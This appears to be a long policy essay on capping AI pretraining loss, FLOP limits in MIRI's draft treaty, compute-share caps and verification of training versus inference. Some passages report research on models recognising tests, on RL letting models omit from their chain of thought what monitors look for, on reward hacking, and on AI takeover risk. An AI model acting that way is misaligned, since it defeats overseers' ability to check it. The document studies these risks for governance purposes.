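The most prominent recent argument for limiting pretraining comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods AI developers use are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a single simple process. That process is training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text.

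Prediction and compression are equivalent because a file-compression program can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. In the ideal code, a token to which the model assigned probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. A better predictor therefore makes smaller files. Pretraining loss is the same quantity averaged over a test text, usually with the natural logarithm:

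loss = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N],

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Some tokens are hard to predict without understanding the subject. The next line of a proof depends on the mathematics, and the next line of a program depends on what the program is for. On this view, a model with a lower loss has learned more about these subjects, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to use what it has learned. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this view, since its method worked on V3 but failed on its small general models.

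Pachocki says that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. He expects more of them, possibly of kinds that nobody is testing for, as log perplexity on OpenAI's test text enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithm is natural). He expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse over the same range, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

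He therefore proposes "common limits" for frontier AI companies. The companies would base the limits on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI employees quickly added that this was not yet a specific proposal. It is also a proposal for companies rather than a treaty, and it does not specify who would judge whether a company has complied.

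#### A limit on loss and a limit on FLOP

A FLOP cap limits the compute used in pretraining, while a loss limit restricts how low the model's pretraining loss can go. The difference grows with time because developers keep finding better data and algorithms. Suppose the threefold yearly efficiency gain that MIRI cites applies fully to pretraining loss. After two years, a developer under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a base model that would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. Under a limit set at the loss that 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today, the same developer would have to stop after about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the FLOP cap to keep it equally strict, but they could leave the loss limit unchanged.

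An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doubted in a personal comment that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

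Loss is harder for an outsider to check, however. An inspector who counts chips can calculate an upper bound on training FLOP without seeing the model. To measure loss, the inspector would need the base model itself, a test text that the developer had not trained on, and permission to run the model on that text. American companies might give a trusted auditor this access, but the United States and China would find it much harder to grant it to each other.

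The companies would also have to agree on units, because loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a total negative log-probability of 140. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, complains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that the correction was easy. They seem to be right, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, but the companies would still have to agree on the test text.

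#### Whether pretraining had stalled

The OpenAI loss figures that Pachocki published with his proposal weaken the premise that Ord and Caputo argued from. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same figures as evidence that pretraining never plateaued.

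The figures support Ord and Caputo better for the period when they were writing. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Ord, however, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, because the company used a small sample of its own code and newer models may have trained on more code than older ones. If the figures are sound, a loss limit would have slowed OpenAI only a little in 2024 and would slow it much more now.

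### Replies to the proposal

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), describes them in some detail.

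**A limit on loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.** Loss describes the base model, so it is the same before and after reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz, who otherwise likes the measure, agrees that it misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal. He also listed the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the lack of a clear link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go.

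**Developers can game the cap.** Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token that contains a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even if the model is otherwise highly capable.

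An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggest that auditors read the training code and data and then briefly train the model themselves to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill gaps in the middle of a text, and either change could raise the measured loss. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, unless the developer deliberately sabotages it.

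**A cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning.** A company barred from improving its base models will put more effort into what the rules still allow. Kaplan believes this route carries a greater risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also expects that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

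Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: the model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would include gains from reinforcement learning. But a developer can only forecast overall ability until the model exists, and MIRI argued for counting FLOP because finding out then may be too late.

#### Support for a limit that may not be enough

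The AI Futures Project supports the limit even though it accepts an especially strong form of the main objection. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That system could then most likely build even more capable ones without breaking the limit on perplexity.

Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. It would still slow one source of progress, and once companies had accepted a shared standard, they could extend it to post-training. The limit would do harm only if it crowded out something better, for example if governments considered the problem solved. They think this danger is smaller than the benefit of having any standard.

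They are more concerned about overhang, which is progress that builds up during a pause and takes effect all at once when the pause ends. If companies can't train better base models but can keep discovering how to, the discoveries accumulate. A company that broke the limit could then quickly catch up to where it would have been without it, and so could a rival that stole the discoveries. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman gives the example of China stealing them, which he expects would abruptly end an American pause.

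Larsen and colleagues note that this problem is slightly smaller because the cap leaves out post-training. Laboratories would use their advances in reinforcement learning as they made them, so less unused progress would pile up. The exemption lets laboratories keep improving their models under the cap, but it also makes the end of the cap less abrupt. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well. Stein-Perlman prefers to cap compute or delay the deployment of new models, because he thinks a limit on the ability of finished models leaves the underlying research untouched.

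### Whether more reinforcement learning would be less safe

If Kaplan is right about the risks of reinforcement learning, a pretraining cap could fail to hold models back and also make them less safe. In reinforcement learning, if a faulty scoring program gives full marks to an answer that cheats, the model learns to cheat. DeepSeek saw a mild form of this when R1's reward for helpfulness kept rising while its programming got worse. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

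But better pretraining also has dangers. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is useful because models have to write down the steps of a hard problem to solve it. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models built on a base with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. The day after Kaplan's article, a LessWrong user, draganover (2026), collected further evidence of this relation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A cap that stopped loss from falling would therefore keep more of a model's reasoning in text that people can read.

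But the study by Wang, Pachocki and colleagues also contains evidence for Kaplan's view. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models generated, can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which could let it leave out whatever a monitor was looking for. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, which shows that reinforcement learning alone can make the reasoning harder to read.

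So lower loss makes the written reasoning less necessary, and reinforcement learning may make it less trustworthy. The study describes both of its measures as imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, and they do not show which kind of damage is worse. Developers can look for faulty environments and repair them, but there is no accepted replacement for reasoning that a model no longer needs to write. This slightly favours Pachocki's view, unless companies under a cap expand reinforcement learning faster than they can check their environments, as Kaplan fears.

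### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about AI rather than on values. Pachocki concedes that a limit on loss does not account for progress outside pretraining, and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. They and the other participants disagree about how much it matters that loss misses this progress, which depends on four questions.

1. **How much can a model improve while its base stays the same?** If the gains soon run out, a pretraining cap sets a real ceiling, only somewhat higher than the base model's own scores suggest. If they continue year after year, the cap merely slows progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates from downloadable models that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace, which he thinks might still be worthwhile.
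2. **Does reinforcement learning stay cheap?** R1's training was small enough to fit under almost any cap that allowed V3. If further gains require runs as large as pretraining itself, a cumulative cap would restrict them, and a state would need many more chips to carry them out in secret.
3. **How far can inference compute go?** Ord's example needs a model that keeps improving over a ten-thousandfold increase. If most models reach a plateau well before that, or improve only on problems whose answers a program can check, then a model below the threshold stays below it in most of the ways that matter.
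4. **Can anyone count and check the rest?** Generating rollouts for training and answering users' questions are nearly the same work for a chip. A rule that covers reinforcement learning is of little use between rivals if inspectors cannot distinguish the two, and a pretraining cap with known gaps might then be the best that they can enforce.

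## Proposals to count post-training and supervise inference

If a pretraining cap misses much of what makes models better, governments could count more than pretraining. MIRI's draft treaty also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A proposal from the AI Futures Project would ration all the computation a company spends on improving its models. Some verification researchers would go further and let monitored data centres run existing models but not train anything. Under wider rules, inspectors have to know more about what the chips are doing, as well as how many there are.

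### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Article IV of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets three limits:

- a ban on any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP;
- a requirement to obtain approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

The agreement defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, plus any training of a model that existed before the agreement. It counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so training with less precise numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, does not lower the count.

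To get approval, the developer gives the agreement's technical body all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. It can also authorise exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medicine.

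MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take, and calls its figures a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake. MIRI set the 10²⁴ limit below the compute used for the leading models of 2025, to leave a margin for the one or two years of algorithmic progress it expected before any agreement took effect. It set the approval threshold at 10²² because models of that size had so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps all three figures.

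The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of models that already exist. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. However, making large changes to them takes many chips, and inspectors can monitor large groups of chips. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models and post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP.

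#### Why the draft also restricts research

As training methods improve, inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers become a concern. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. MIRI worries in particular about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because it might come with little warning.

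Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and MIRI's notes apply this to algorithms for post-training and inference as well as pretraining. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors find an unlisted technique, that is evidence of forbidden research.

The post-training limit depends heavily on this research ban. The s1 experiment nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest with about seven H100 chip hours of fine-tuning. That is at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the amount that requires approval. A FLOP limit low enough to stop such work would also restrict hobbyists, so only the research ban could restrain it.

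That ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs. MIRI suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. It thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. It accepts that a small group with ordinary hardware might escape notice, though it is mainly thinking of people pursuing quite different approaches to AI. Post-training research can also be done on a small scale. DeepSeek, for example, tested its reinforcement learning algorithm on a model far smaller than V3.

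### R1 against the post-training limit

R1 is a good test of the 10²³ limit. Under the agreement V3 would be an existing model, and DeepSeek turned it into R1 entirely through post-training. Whether R1 breaks the limit depends on how fast the chips ran. At V3's pretraining speed, R1's 147,000 chip hours come to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost twice the limit. At a third of that speed they come to 6 × 10²², which is allowed. The dividing line is

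10²³ FLOP ÷ (147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip,

or about 56% of the pretraining speed.

DeepSeek's published settings imply a much lower speed, so R1 probably fell well below the limit. Based on those settings, R1-Zero, the larger of the two reinforcement learning projects, used an estimated 6 × 10²¹ to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The limit would have allowed a run about four to sixteen times as large. If the low estimate is right, DeepSeek would not have needed approval for R1-Zero.

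MIRI may have thought its limit was stricter than it is. It puts R1's total training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with Epoch AI's early estimate for R1-Zero. That estimate was six times the limit and much too high. If negotiators want the limit to exclude training like R1's, they will have to set it below 10²³ FLOP.

Inspectors who have the training code can calculate a ceiling on a reinforcement learning run's compute in advance, much as for pretraining, without guessing the chips' speed. The settings give the number of answers the model will generate and the maximum length of each. If all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had reached the 32,768-token maximum that applied for most of the run, the run would have used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, leaving out attention. The ceiling may be several times the compute actually used.

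The result also depends on what counts as one run. At the highest estimate, R1-Zero alone used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over the limit, while R1's own reinforcement learning used about 5 × 10²² FLOP and would have been allowed, even though R1 built on R1-Zero's output.

### What the allowance for existing models leaves open

The draft freezes the stock of strong base models at whatever exists when the agreement begins, so each year the agreement is delayed leaves better models to build on. If post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, as Larsen and colleagues suspect, the 10²³ limit and the research ban provide the restraint, and the 10²⁴ limit does little.

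The post-training limit is tighter for larger models. The limit of 10²³ FLOP equals 3% of V3's pretraining compute, but only 0.1% for a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger models also use more compute per token. The limit is enough to generate and learn from about 340 billion tokens of rollouts with V3, but only about 34 billion with a model that has ten times as many active parameters. However, a stronger base model wastes fewer of its rollouts.

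A more serious gap is that the limits apply to each run, and neither the definitions nor Article IV contains a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could post-train an existing model with 9 × 10²² FLOP and do the same a year later. Read literally, the draft permits both runs, although together they use 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The inspectors could stop the second run, since both runs need approval. If the technical body saw a security risk, it could also lower the limit immediately for thirty days, and for longer if neither the United States nor China objected. But an inspector who refused a run would be using discretion, with no figure in the treaty to support the refusal, and that is likely to cause disputes between rivals. The inspectors would not review smaller runs, which need no approval.

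Negotiators could instead make the post-training limit cumulative, with one running total for each model and everything derived from it, counted from the day the agreement began. This would require a register of which model came from which, and that would be hard to keep for models that anyone can download.

Distillation raises a similar question because the definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts parameters but does not settle whether to count the computation another model used to write the training examples. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount that requires approval. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and that the effect of post-training and inference on ability is much less certain than that of pretraining.

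### How existing laws count

The European Union and California already count post-training compute, but only to decide which developers have duties. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act use the broadest count, which is cumulative.

The guidelines apply a different test to a company that modifies someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, it takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of V3's training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the highest estimate for R1. Another company could therefore have downloaded V3 and trained R1 from it without becoming a provider under this test. Because DeepSeek trained R1 itself, the compute counted towards its own model's total, which still fell short of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

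California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether computation used to generate such data counts. The law's duties fall on developers who have used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves, and not on a company that only fine-tunes another's frontier model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

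| | MIRI's draft | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of exceeding it | Ban | Duties | Duties |
| Successive stages of training | Counted run by run | Added together | Added together |
| Synthetic data | Unclear | Mostly counted | Not mentioned |
| Changing another company's model | Limited to 10²³ FLOP per run | Provider's duties above one third of the original compute | Duties only if the company's own compute exceeds the threshold |
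| Compute used to serve users | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

A treaty could combine the two laws' rule for adding up stages with MIRI's draft rule for changes to existing models, since each is the better rule on its subject. It would also need a way to check the totals. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement of the current rules depends on companies' own reports, because nobody yet has a technical way to verify training. Self-reporting may be tolerable within one country, where a government can demand records and punish false ones, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between the United States and China.

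#### A lower threshold for reasoning models

None of these rules imposes a duty or limit based on how much computation is spent running a model. Ord suggests a partial fix: a lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length. A government would still classify each model once, based on its training, but the lower threshold would allow for the extra ability that users can get from the model later.

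It is hard to say how much lower the threshold should be. By Ord's rough conversion, using ten thousand times the normal inference compute is equivalent to using a thousand times the training compute. To account for that much inference, the European Union would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²² FLOP, and MIRI considers models trained with that little compute harmless. A smaller reduction would cover fewer models but would miss the extreme uses that concerned Ord.

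The reasoning-model category is also unstable. As s1 showed, someone with a few chip hours can teach an ordinary model to reason at length. A model could be exempt under the higher threshold at release and subject to the lower one a week later, after a change too small to count as a significant new training run. A regulator could avoid this by assuming that every capable model will become a reasoning model, but that amounts to lowering the threshold for everyone. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says that policymakers keep training thresholds, despite fierce debate over their usefulness, because no viable alternative has appeared.

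### A cap on the share of computation spent on research

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed capping the share of a company's total computation that goes into making AI more capable, rather than limiting individual training runs (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The cap would cover training, experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, and any internal use of models that supports this work. It would not apply to serving customers, safety research or monitoring for misuse.

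This removes the need to decide where pretraining ends. Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, and rollouts that help train a better model count towards the cap. Answers to customers also count if the company later trains on them. In their illustration, the cap reduces the share of a company's computation used for work on capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

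The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip hours, the model, the data and whether the output goes into training. It would convert different chips to a common unit and classify each job with help from AI and human reviewers. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

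Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary has many difficult cases and that a determined company could defeat their basic auditing method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

Unlike a fixed limit, a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities allows more computation as a company's total grows. In the article announcing the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Moving from 66% to 15% cuts the computation for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. But if a company's total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, 15% of the total would equal the amount used before the cap after about 13 months. The company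 would still have less computation for capabilities than it would without the cap. Larsen and Dean say that the delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

Capping the share of computation would build up an overhang, as a limit on loss would. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company could move its chips back to research once the cap ended and make rapid progress. This overhang would consist of chips that a company can put to another use immediately, rather than the unused discoveries that a limit on loss leaves.

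The proposal is mainly for American companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. They see domestic rules as a possible start for an international agreement. Such an agreement would require each government to trust the other's logs or be able to check them.

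### Telling rollouts from ordinary answers

A cumulative cap and a cap on research both depend on recognising reinforcement learning. Chips in a reinforcement-learning run spend most of their time generating rollouts, which is the same work as answering customers. The content may look similar too, since customers also ask models to solve mathematics problems and fix code.

The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the properties of a training run and the uses of a model at inference time among the things a verification system might attest to. These are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, because the model generates text during training too. An inspector who knows that a model generated a trillion tokens still has to find out whether they were for customers or for training.

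Article VII of MIRI's draft gives inspectors several sources of evidence, including cameras, power and heat measurements, network traffic and the operator's own declarations. The most promising physical difference between training and inference is that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips. The technical body could therefore require slow connections in data centres that may only run models. Slow connections would also hamper reinforcement learning, because the chips still have to update the parameters together and distribute the new version. But a smaller part of reinforcement learning than of pretraining needs fast connections, and the approach depends on training methods staying as they are. Partly for this reason, the draft restricts research on training spread across many sites.

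Dean and Larsen's logs record what each job was for, which distinguishes jobs that are physically similar. An auditor inside a company can use the logs to trace a rollout from the model that generated it to the training job that used it. A foreign inspector may not get that access, because the same records reveal the company's training methods and its customers' data.

### Agreements that permit only inference

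A simpler rule would forbid all training in monitored data centres and allow them only to run declared models. Inspectors would have to establish that each model in use was on an approved list and that its parameters had not changed. They would no longer have to count rollouts or add up runs.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors might check that the declared model produced a given output. Devices on the network cables record what goes into and out of the chips. The system then commits to each record by fixing a short digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone later altered the record. Inspectors choose records at random and rerun the computation with the declared model on separate machines with no outside connection. If the results match, the declared model produced the recorded output.

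Random choice keeps the cost low. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 tests give a 95% chance of detecting at least one, whether the data centre produced a million records or a billion. The formula assumes that a test always recognises a false record. In practice, the same model can give slightly different results on different runs, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences or make the computation exactly repeatable.

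Such a test is well suited to detecting reinforcement learning inside a declared facility. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters at every step (R1-Zero's run had 10,400), so later rollouts no longer come from the declared model. A run that long should produce obvious mismatches, even though each rollout on its own looks like an ordinary answer.

Recomputation cannot show how outputs are used afterwards. The roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for distillation were largely answers from models whose parameters were fixed at the time. A test would have correctly classified generating those answers as inference, though their purpose was training. Recomputation also covers only the computation that passes through the recording devices, so an agreement needs separate ways of finding undeclared chips. A match also does not show that the declared model is safe or that its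 user has an acceptable purpose.

What permitted models are used for may become the larger problem. MIRI's draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through their own research. It warns that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. By November 2026, Dean and Larsen counted companies' internal coding agents among the possible inputs to capabilities research. If a permitted model can do useful AI research, a data centre that only runs it can still help produce a better one. MIRI intends its system to support rules about forbidden uses as well as approved models, but inspectors would then have to examine what people ask the models to do.

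#### How ready the tools are

Confidential computing might let inspectors check a workload without seeing it. It uses protected areas of a chip that encrypt the data inside and can certify which program is running. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, notes that this requires trust in the company that designed and made the chip and usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions are also generally impractical for the largest models. Since the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, China might be especially reluctant to rely on them.

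Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. They would let an operator prove mathematically to an inspector that a computation followed the agreed rules, without revealing the data or the parameters. Recent studies of AI governance regard this as promising but impractical for the largest models, though Peigné and colleagues argue that it is possible even for frontier training. A working system would be valuable for a cumulative cap, because a government could prove how much training it had done without revealing its methods.

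David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none of the technical tools is ready for deployment yet. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. MIRI's draft likewise requires operators to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing.

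Researchers disagree about which tools to develop first. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. The argument for this order is that checking whether a permitted model produced an output is arguably easier than checking a whole training run, and is enough to support a pause. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, a response to growing interest in the approach, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into it. She accepts that the work is useful and does not want researchers to rush into verifying training instead.

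The choice affects which agreements governments could sign. With tools that verify only inference, they could stop training in monitored data centres, but they could not enforce a cumulative cap or a post-training limit such as 10²³ FLOP there, because both require tools that can verify training. They would also have to either forbid the medical models and safety work that MIRI's draft exempts or permit them without a reliable check.

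## How much models improve when the pretrained model stays the same

A pretraining cap leaves developers free to improve models after pretraining, so its value depends on how large those improvements are. The most direct evidence comes from models with nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their own models in November and December 2026, while debating whether companies should agree to a limit on loss. In the same weeks, Vladimir Ivanov measured the loss of models that anyone can download.

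### Equal losses and unequal scores

Comparing loss with ability requires a single measure of ability. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. A higher score means a model does better across the benchmarks, but the size of a point depends on the statistical method, and a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same practical improvement as one at the top.

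Anthropic keeps its own version of this index, and Kaplan compared its scores with OpenAI's published losses. The fullest account of his figures is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
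| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. Their losses are almost identical, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scores 22 points higher. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take about 19 months, but OpenAI released o3 11 months after GPT-4o.

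GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four older models. It is larger than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, but it scores 12 points lower than o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3.

Anthropic has a stake in this debate and calculated these scores itself, but Epoch AI's public index supports them. It rates o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, each with a 90% interval about three points wide. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 is much too large to be measurement error.

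Loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it by having the base model predict each token of the test text immediately, without reasoning first. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

The figures include no reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base, so they do not show that pretraining had stopped mattering. If the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning simply added together, such a model would have scored about 159. It would have scored higher if a better base also makes reinforcement learning more productive, as DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest.

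According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. A government that wants to prevent dangerous models needs to know the maximum, the level of ability that no model with a permitted loss can exceed. o3 shows how far a model's ability can exceed that of others with the same loss.

### Anthropic's own models

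Kaplan also published Anthropic's losses, which go back to the first Claude model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Claude's loss of 0.237 therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but Anthropic released it on 9 November.

| Claude model | Date | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
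|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
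| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, and the last scores 10.5 points above the first. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Claude 3.6 Sonnet lacked this ability but still scored about three points above its predecessor, so better post-training probably helped even without long reasoning. However, three points is close to the uncertainty in the scores, so this is weak evidence.

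More recent models suggest that these gains continued after the switch to reasoning. Fable 5.1 has nearly the same loss as Fable 5, and it scored 4.7 points higher two months later. Fable 5.2 has nearly the same loss as Anthropic's unreleased model from August, and it scored 3.6 points higher. Two pairs are too few to calculate a meaningful annual rate.

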